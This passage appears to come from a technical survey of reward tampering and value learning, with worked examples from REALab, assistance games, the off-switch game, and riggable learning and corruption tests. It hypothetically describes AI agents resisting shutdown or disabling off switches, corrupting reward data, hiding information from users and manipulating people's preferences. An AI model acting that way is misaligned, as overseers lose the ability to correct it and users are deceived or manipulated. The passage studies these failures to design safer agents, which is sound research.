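Kumar and colleagues intended the platform as a "unit test", a basic check to run on an agent design before using it where tampering matters. The blocks represent things like a user's opinions. In their example, a personal assistant could encourage its user to depend on addictive games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy. An agent fails the test if it moves the blocks to raise its reward. An agent that leaves them alone may have no incentive to tamper, or may not have discovered that it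 can. Kumar and colleagues explain the design and leave extensive experiments to later work.

### Scoring an action that the agent does not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a training method based on decoupled feedback. The agent picks two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a person, or a program standing in for a person, to score how much they approve of the other. The agent learns only from that score.

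Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. The table gives the average score the agent would see for each action.

| Training method | Score for working | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, while the agent presses half the time | 6 | 5 |
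| Decoupled, while the agent presses a tenth of the time | 2 | 1 |

Under the standard method, pressing looks better by 9. With decoupled feedback, both scores rise by the same amount, because the agent is equally likely to have just pressed the button whichever action it asks about. Working always looks better by 1, so the agent learns to work.

The general argument takes one line. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the action k that the agent asks about, c the amount that corruption adds, and g(k) the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. The average update is

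E[(δ(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)].

The second term splits into two factors because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The factor E[g(k)] is zero because the action probabilities must still add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. This leaves the update the agent would have made without corruption.

As in Theorem 27, corruption does not affect what the agent optimises, but the reason is different. An integrated agent knows that it has tampered and discounts the data accordingly, while this agent has no beliefs about tampering. The person also does not need to recognise tampering or penalise it specifically.

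The proof relies on the corruption adding the same amount to every score. If the button added 10 only to scores for pressing, an agent that pressed half the time would see an average of 5 for pressing and 1 for working. The method also requires the person to foresee the long-term consequences of each action, because the agent chooses whatever has the highest approval at the moment, without planning ahead. In the experiments, a program provided approval that already took those consequences into account.

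Uesato and colleagues report that standard agents tampered in REALab, while agents with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well. They believed theirs was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning with neural-network policies. The results show that one form of decoupling can work for neural networks under favourable assumptions, but not how well it would work when a person's approval is sometimes wrong or when corruption affects some questions more than others.

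### Free rewards in experiments from 2026

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Chase Metoyer examined a different form of tampering. The agents learned tasks in small grid worlds, such as finding a key and opening a door. Each agent earned a reward for completing the task and also for relieving any of four simulated "needs", which it could do by seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. An automated search had set the strength of each need to help the agents learn.

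Metoyer then retrained agents with this reward on one of the tasks, with and without a free action that set every need to zero. The action gave the agent the full reward for relieving its needs without requiring any progress on the task.

| Result over 20 runs | Without the free action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 | 4 |
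| Average reward per episode from relieving needs | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The first row averages the success rate over the whole of training, so it measures both how quickly an agent learned and how good it became. Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction of collapse before running the test. In a separate set of runs, agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, so the extra reward was apparently worse than none when the free action was available.

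The agents gained very little from the free action. The reward from needs could not exceed about 0.64 per episode, and a single use at the start collected all of it. After that, the action earned only small amounts as the need for new views grew again. By the last tenth of training, the agents were using it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions, and their behaviour was still close to random. Easy rewards may have kept the agents from learning the task. That explanation fits the figures at least as well as the idea that the agents had settled on a plan to keep tampering.

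Metoyer concludes that selecting a reward in one environment doesn't protect against a form of tampering that the environment didn't contain. The evidence is narrow, as it comes from one task, one selected reward, one learning algorithm and an action that carried no penalty. The agents also weren't trying to infer R*. Their training rewarded the same quantity that resetting a need changed.

Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), used needs designed by a person. In each of four conditions, all 20 agents met the study's criterion for tampering, and typical agents used the free action between about 39 and 173 times per episode. Only one agent solved the task in one of these conditions, and none did in another, whereas all 20 solved it when the action was unavailable. But the best possible policy for the same kind of reward, calculated directly, used the action only once or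 twice and reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps.

Everitt and Hutter's theorems describe which policies an agent values most, but in this case the trained agents did not find the highest-value policy. Even if designers could prove that the best policy for an objective leaves the reward data alone, they would still have to check whether training produces an agent that follows it.

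## When the data come from a person the agent can influence

So far, the drinks robot has treated the person mostly as a source of messages with a known accuracy. Real people choose what to tell a machine, often with its likely response in mind, and their wishes may change while it works for them. An *assistance game* accounts for the person's choice of what to tell the machine by modeling the person as a second decision-maker.

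Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game has two players, a person and a robot.

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a reward parameter θ from a prior that both players know. The parameter determines R*, and only the person sees it.
2. At each step, both players observe the state of the world and choose an action.
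3. Each player then sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, although the robot never observes it.

The robot in this game is an integrated Bayesian agent. It has one prior over both the world and R*, and it plans with the same posterior that it updates on the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's action depends only on these and the person's own knowledge of θ.

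Theorem 27 still doesn't carry over neatly, because the person's actions are events in the world as well as data. The robot can have reasons to influence those actions that are unrelated to learning R*, as with the message that prompted the kitchen staff to make a pot of coffee.

### A person who teaches

The person also has a reason to make her actions informative. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items of her choice. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

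Suppose every value of θ is equally likely at first, and hers is 0.52. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot concludes only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, and the total is worth 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is worth 51. Her own items are worth 0.04 less than before, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

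Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if they were alone. That assumption is part of the likelihood, so a robot that makes it will misinterpret the actions of someone who is trying to teach it. The assumption can also limit what the robot learns from someone who isn't trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the probability the robot assigns to the true goal can stay below 1 when every action that is best for that goal is also best for another goal.

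For example, suppose half of all people drink only coffee, and the rest are happy with either drink and ask for each equally often. After a request for coffee, the robot's belief that only coffee will do is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

even if nobody ever makes a mistake. If tea is easier to make, the robot may bring tea. The paper analyses a solution in which the person chooses actions that inform the robot and the robot interprets them accordingly.

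Researchers have also begun to study larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work mostly used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game repeated many times, in which the assistant sees the person's action but not her preference, and then observes the reward. Observing the reward makes learning easier, but it also reintroduces a reward signal that could be corrupted.

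### Why an uncertain robot keeps its off switch

A person who switches a robot off also gives it data about R*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would want to leave her able to do so. The robot has a plan whose value to her, U, is known to her but not to the robot. It has three options:

- go ahead without giving her a say, for example by disabling its off switch, which is worth U
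- propose the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws U from a probability distribution.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 8. The robot would give up as much as 4 to keep its off switch working.

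In general, the advantage of waiting for a person who never errs is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because her decision tells the robot whether U is positive.

This works only if the robot treats the switch as evidence. If lightning were as likely to switch it off during a good plan as during a bad one, waiting would never do better than the better of the other two options. A robot that replaced its uncertainty with the average value of 4 would also gain nothing by waiting.

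A person who sometimes makes the wrong choice gives weaker evidence. The table uses the same two values for the plan and an equal chance that she errs in either direction.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 3.9% |
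| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which she errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she intervened at random.

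A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool illustrates the case where the second term is larger. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot was less useful to the person, and that its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior.

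### When the robot's model is wrong

These results hold only if the robot's beliefs about R* are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown order.

In the first example, θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so the risky option appears to be worth 2 or 54. A faulty robot therefore always takes the risky option, whatever the person recommends. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the person uses.

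An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot believes that continuing is worth at least 2. Under its reward function, no sensible person would order a shutdown, so it treats the order as a mistake and could disobey even if it knew θ perfectly.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey. The person can order the safe option first and a shutdown second. This plan earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can.

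Rewarding the robot for shutting down also fails. A large reward makes robots that are working properly shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if the robot would lose some reward by avoiding the switch, but not if it can gain even a little by using the switch's parts for something else.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures. In the off-switch example, suppose the plan is harmful 20% of the time but the robot's prior rules this out. The robot will attribute every press of the switch to human error, and will disable the switch if it thinks the human ever errs. It then achieves 4 on average instead of up to 8.

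In one proposed safeguard, the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that passes this test because it can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. The person always chooses the good action and the robot predicts her choice perfectly, but it performs the bad one after the trial ends.

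### When the robot has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide.

The example with 80% confidence shows why. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 8 − 12 × 0.1 = 6.8. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, watch her until it was certain whether the plan was good, and go ahead only if it was. This would be worth 8 if watching took no time or effort.

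Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty to control it. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two would achieve 0.5 on whichever is correct, and people acting without the AI would achieve 0.7. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown if it could then find out which function is correct and achieve 1.

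The AI doesn't need to have done the learning already. It resists shutdown now because it expects to learn later.

Arbital argues that if a designer made the AI believe it can't learn any more from people, this would conflict with the AI's reason for deferring to them, which is that they act in ways that suit the correct utility function. If they do, their behaviour is evidence of what that function is. If some of the AI's uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI acts on the average of the remaining candidate utility functions, as it would on a fixed goal.

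Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about which colour that is. This AI has a reason to listen to people's views on colour but not to their objections to the paperclips.

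Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent can harmlessly stop deferring if what it has learned is right. If R* is among the candidates and the likelihood is correct, the robot that disables its switch to get 8 instead of 6.8 serves the person better by her own standard. If the robot reaches a wrong conclusion, its prior or likelihood was wrong, and the same error would have made its earlier deference unreliable.

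Arbital agrees with this reply that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to the values they intended, they could let the AI learn and improve itself without worrying about keeping control. The disagreement is about whether anyone can write such a prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour fits any set of preferences is a reason to doubt that anyone can.

The reply therefore answers the charge that learning itself makes the agent dangerous, but it does not resolve the critics' main worry. They wanted an off switch that would still work if the prior was wrong, and uncertainty about R* does not provide one. That uncertainty may still help while the agent has a lot left to learn and people are its best source of information.

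### When a well-informed assistant hides information

An assistant with correct beliefs about R* may still corrupt what the person sees, as the assistant did when it faked the choice between two computers. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and earned the same immediate reward, but given her a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense.

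If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. In one example, an assistant tries to install some software, which works half the time, on a machine that keeps no record of errors. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a record, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant first switches the record on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to switch the record on, even though this shows her when the installation failed.

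An assistant with private information, like the one that removed incompatible software versions from a list, may do better by hiding things. Emmons and colleagues simulated a more general version of this choice. Each of five products is worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. For some or all of the products, the person can see only the first number and the assistant only the second. The assistant can hide products from the person but can't tell her anything, and she then picks one.

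For a person who always takes the product with the highest number she can see, the average results are easy to calculate.

| Products hidden | Value if the assistant sees none of its numbers | Value if it sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding the products with the lowest second numbers steers her towards better ones, but it also stops her from using what she knows about the hidden products. If the assistant has no private information to convey, it only loses by hiding them. The simulations showed the same pattern, and the best number of products to hide rose with the amount of private information the assistant had.

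They also varied how carefully the person chose. When she chose almost at random, an assistant that could see two of its numbers did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. This can happen even though the assistant knows less than she does, because she barely uses what she knows.

These results don't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns one decision-maker and a source that doesn't react. Here, the person can infer something about what the assistant knows from what it hides. Emmons and colleagues therefore propose a second definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's whole policy and assumes that the person knows that policy. They prove that, under this definition, some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference.

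They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world. Interference leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong, so they don't call it deception. Someone who didn't know the policy could be systematically wrong, for example by concluding that the hidden products didn't exist.

If the assistant could tell her what it knows, it would not need to hide anything for this purpose. It could still interfere for the two other reasons Emmons and colleagues identify, which are to learn her preferences from a faked choice and to spare her a confusing choice. The simulated person followed a simple formula, so the results don't show how often real people would be better off.

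### If the agent can change what the person wants

Theorem 27 requires R* to be fixed. Suppose the drinks robot can persuade anyone to want coffee, with certainty and without effort. The value of doing so depends on whether the person's wish before or after the persuasion counts.

| | Judged by the wish at the time of serving | Judged by the original wish |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the person alone and follows the message | 0.72 | 0.72 |
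| Robot persuades the person to want coffee and serves it | 1 | 0.5 |

If the new wish counts, the robot gains 0.28 by persuading the person. It correctly predicts that the person will want the coffee, and it doesn't deceive itself about any data.

One could keep R* fixed by defining it as "serve whatever the person wants at the time". Theorem 27 would then apply, and the robot would have no direct incentive to overwrite the message. But the person's wish would now be part of the world, like the temperature of the room, and the robot would still change it. An integrated agent with no direct incentive to corrupt its data can therefore still change what the people described by the data want.

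In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting the reward function change over time. At each step, the AI's action affects both the state of the world and the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating θ as part of the state of the world doesn't settle which version of the person should judge the AI.

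In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but afterwards he believes the theories and rates seeing more of them at 100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, whereas leaving him alone would get it 0. It will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more steps ahead.

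### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock in early preferences |
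| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, with no planning ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to know which set is correct |
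| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can still try to influence him. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him more of them. If he later loses interest by chance, it will try to win him back. The initial reward does seem to work for the drinks robot, since persuasion is then worth 0.5 against 0.72.

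An AI that serves a person's original preferences can even have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate it once he became one. The AI should push him into poetry and keep him there according to his initial preferences, even though he would rate every later step at −10.

Several current methods resemble objectives in the table, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the comparison involves simplifications. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can score well.

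Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives. If persuading the person to want coffee reduced the robot's reward by 1, the robot would need to serve at least four drinks to make up the loss at 0.28 per drink. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for an AI that can change a person's preferences once and permanently. If the change leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy without it, an AI that uses the real-time objective and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

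But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid it. No single planning horizon removes the incentives for both immediate and delayed influence.

ParetoUD avoids choosing between versions of the person. It allows only policies that every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, which in symbols is

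EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is expected reward as θ judges it and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among these policies, it picks one that no other permitted policy could improve on for one θ without making things worse for another. For Bob, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose a student rates maths lessons at −100 before taking any and at 100 once she has learned to enjoy them. The formal model doesn't distinguish her from Bob, so an AI that uses the real-time objective will influence them both, and one that uses ParetoUD will influence neither.

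## Conditions and designs that do not need an integrated agent

An integrated Bayesian agent can't gain by steering what it learns because it calculates the same expected belief about R* under every policy. A single distribution guarantees this equality, but designers might get it in other ways, and they have reason to try because an integrated agent is hard to build.

### When a message sets the goal

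Suppose the drinks robot's designers tell it to want whatever the message says. If the screen reads "coffee", the robot earns 1 for serving coffee and nothing for tea. If it reads "tea", the robot earns 0.6 for serving tea and nothing for coffee. The message now defines the robot's goal instead of reporting what the person wants. Leaving the message alone is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

and overwriting it is worth 1.

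A robot with a separate reward predictor overwrites the message because the predictor interprets forged messages incorrectly. The robot here knows that it forged the message, but a forged message sets its goal just as well as a genuine one. Better information about the channel therefore wouldn't stop it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent can push the process's expected result in this way. The paper mentions an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm has a reason to tell the user the password.

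### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The paper describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. Averaging the reward functions with these weights gives

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R,

which is itself a reward function. For example, an equal mixture of the coffee and tea functions gives 0.5 for serving coffee and 0.3 for serving tea.

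A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy. The process is riggable when the message defines the goal, because the expected reward function is the equal mixture if the robot leaves the message alone and the coffee function if it doesn't.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment. Let μ be an environment, meaning a full description of how the world responds to whatever the agent does. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that

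P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over environments. The agent can then change its mind about R only by learning which environment it is in. An integrated drinks robot learns like this, because the person's wish is part of the environment and the message is evidence about it.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. To see why, average the formula above over the histories that a policy might produce. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of P(μ | h) is the prior P(μ), so the average of P(R | h) is

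Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ),

and the policy no longer appears.

A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. In the paper's running example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| Child's belief about the parents | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
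|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be either career | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Yes | No |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | No | No |

In the middle row, the child can't predict which answer either parent will give, so the child can't favour a career by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's goal then depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the parents determines what that goal should have been.

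Theorem 4 is a partial converse. If the set of environments is rich enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough. An agent using either process makes the same predictions, assigns the same values and has the same optimal behaviour.

The uninfluenceable counterpart can look strange. The one for the middle row assigns the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to the environment in which both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of banker and doctor to the environments in which they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the two cases are equally likely, so their reward functions average to the banker function, although neither case has that reward function.

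The theorem also implies that an uninfluenceable process can be bad. The chess agent that inverts its goal before the coin toss uses an unriggable process, so some uninfluenceable process produces the same behaviour. A simpler example is "find out what the person wants and do the opposite", which is uninfluenceable whenever "find out what the person wants and do it" is.

### Accepting a loss under every candidate

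Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Being a banker is worth 10 if the goal is banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 if the goal is medicine. Asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal is right.

| | Reward by the banker function | Reward by the doctor function |
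|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child asks the mother, because that makes the banker reward function the goal, for a reward of 9, while asking the father makes the doctor reward function the goal, for a reward of 1.

The drinks robot would do the same if overwriting the message carried a penalty of 0.1. Overwriting it and serving coffee would be worth 0.9, which is still more than 0.8. Yet leaving the message alone and serving coffee regardless of what it says would score 0.1 higher under both the coffee function and the tea function.

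Proposition 6 in the paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Theorem 7 proves that for every riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions, keeping the structure of the process intact, so that the best policy does accept such a loss. A riggable process can therefore avoid this loss in a particular task only because of that task's rewards.

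Designers can also remove rigging with algebra. They choose a default policy, calculate the reward function it would lead to on average, and add a correction whenever another action would shift that average. Suppose the default is to leave the message alone. If the robot overwrites it, the correction turns the coffee function back into the equal mixture, so serving coffee is worth 0.5, less than the 0.8 for leaving the message alone. The method requires designers to know how every action would shift the average, and the corrections can create reward functions that nobody proposed, such as 1.5 times one candidate minus half of another.

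### Testing where the predictor's beliefs will go

The *corruption test* in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report applies the same idea to an agent with a separate predictor. It assumes that the predictor is a Bayesian reasoner with its own distribution, P̂, and that the planner uses P. Before choosing a policy, the planner works out what the predictor will believe on average after seeing the data. The agent may use a policy π only if, for every candidate R,

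P̂(R | d) = Σ P(d′ | d, π) · P̂(R | d, d′),

where d is the data so far and the sum runs over the future data d′. The left side is the predictor's present belief, and the right side is the planner's expectation of its future belief.

An integrated agent passes automatically, because P̂ and P are the same. In the drinks example, the predictor treats every message as genuine. The policy of leaving the message alone passes because it keeps the predictor's average belief in coffee at 0.5, while the policy of overwriting it fails because it is certain to raise that belief to 0.9.

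The designers don't have to list the forms of tampering they want to exclude. But the test catches only tampering that shifts the average, as the table shows for a robot that always serves the drink named in the message.

| What the robot does to the message | Predictor's average belief in coffee | Passes the test? | Predictor's score | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.5 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
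| Overwrites it with "coffee" | 0.9 | No | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Changes half of "tea" messages to "coffee" | 0.7 | No | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Replaces it with the result of a coin toss | 0.5 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Swaps the two labels | 0.5 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The robot can no longer gain by pushing the predictor towards coffee, but it does not prefer an honest message to a coin toss or to swapped labels. If swapping the labels saved it any effort, it would swap them, and the person would get the right drink only 10% of the time. An integrated robot would correct for the swap and avoid the coin toss.

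The robot may even prefer to forge messages. Suppose the predictor treats messages in capital letters as 99% accurate. The robot could replace each message with "COFFEE" or "TEA" at random. The average belief stays at 0.5, so the policy passes the test, and the predictor's score for serving the named drink rises to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The test removes the robot's reason to favour one conclusion, but the robot still gains by making the predictor more confident in *some* conclusion, whether or not it is true.

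### What Theorem 28 requires

According to Theorem 28 in the 2018 report, an agent using corruption detection has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. The proof relies on a stricter condition than the test above. The predictor's expected belief must equal its present belief for each sequence of actions and observations, not just on average over all sequences.

The drinks robot example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the robot chooses the drink by tossing a coin. If it tosses the coin privately and leaves the message alone, the predictor's average score is 0.4. If it overwrites the message with the result of the toss and serves the drink named there, the average score is 0.72. Both policies serve the same drinks with the same probabilities, whatever the person wants, and both pass the simple test. But the robot still has a direct incentive to forge the message, because doing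 so gives a higher score.

The stricter condition excludes the forgery because, whenever the forging robot serves coffee, the predictor's belief in coffee is 0.9, not 0.5. But the same is true of a robot that reads the genuine message and serves the drink it names, so the condition excludes that policy too. It allows the robot to leave the message alone and serve coffee regardless.

Once this condition holds, the predictor's future beliefs no longer affect the calculation, and the agent values each permitted policy by the predictor's *present* beliefs. A stationary reward function scores plans the same way and has the same drawback, which is that a message the robot is not permitted to plan to use is worth nothing to it in advance. Everitt and Hutter describe corruption tests as a way to keep the integrated agent's good properties. In this example, though, neither version gives the robot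 the integrated robot's reason to protect an honest message.

Sometimes no policy passes the test. Everitt and Hutter say this may happen when the planner can perfectly predict what the predictor will learn, but it can also happen when the planner knows less. Suppose the planner already knows that the person wants coffee, perhaps because it overheard them say so, while the predictor still gives this a probability of 0.5. The planner then expects an honest message to move the predictor's belief to 0.82 on average, so leaving the message alone fails the test, as does overwriting it. If the robot could also replace the message with a coin toss, the test would allow that forgery even though it rejects the honest message.

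Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy, rather than with the present belief. If the default is to leave the message alone, the baseline is 0.82. The honest policy then passes, and overwriting, at 0.9, still fails. They expect this change to help only somewhat. The designer also has to choose the default.

### Value reinforcement learning

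An earlier form of this constraint appeared in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. The paper covers only a single step, in which the agent takes an action a, the world enters a state s, and the agent receives a signal r.

The agent has two distributions, B and C. B gives the probabilities of states and of the signals the agent expects to observe, including signals from a sensor it has altered. C gives the probability of each candidate utility function u, assuming that the signal is the true utility of the state.

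Without a constraint, this agent is no safer than one that maximises reward. Because C models every signal as accurate, the expected utility of a state after signal r is r, and the agent ranks its actions exactly as a reward-maximiser would.

In a chess example of this problem, the agent can either keep the game level or lose it. A level game is worth 0 under both candidates. A loss is worth −1 under the correct candidate, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the other, which has probability 1/3. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it takes the signal as proof of the second candidate, so it values this plan at 1.

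The constraint allows an action only if B and C assign the same probability to every signal in every state the action could lead to. Everitt and Hutter call such actions *consistency-preserving*. Fixing the sensor at 1 and losing is not consistency-preserving, because a signal of 1 is certain under B but has a probability of 1/3 under C.

The result depends on three main assumptions:

- B and C agree in every state where the sensor works properly.
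- At least one available action is consistency-preserving.
- The sensor works properly unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

Under the constraint, Theorem 14 shows that the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · Σ C(u) · u(s),

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner sum over utility functions. The signal has disappeared from the formula. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the 0 for keeping the game level.

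The third assumption links the absence of an incentive to interfere to actual learning. Everitt and Hutter argue that since the agent gains nothing by interfering, it will leave its sensor alone and the signals will be genuine. They add that interference usually takes effort the agent could spend on something else. However, they acknowledge that the agent might still corrupt the signal by accident, or someone else might corrupt it.

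Some tampering also passes the constraint. In a level game every candidate predicts a signal of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes, and so does one that swaps 1 and −1. Everitt and Hutter say both are also allowed in the lost game, but their definition doesn't support this with the example's probabilities. A stuck sensor would show 0, which neither candidate predicts, and a swapped one would pass only if the two candidates were equally probable.

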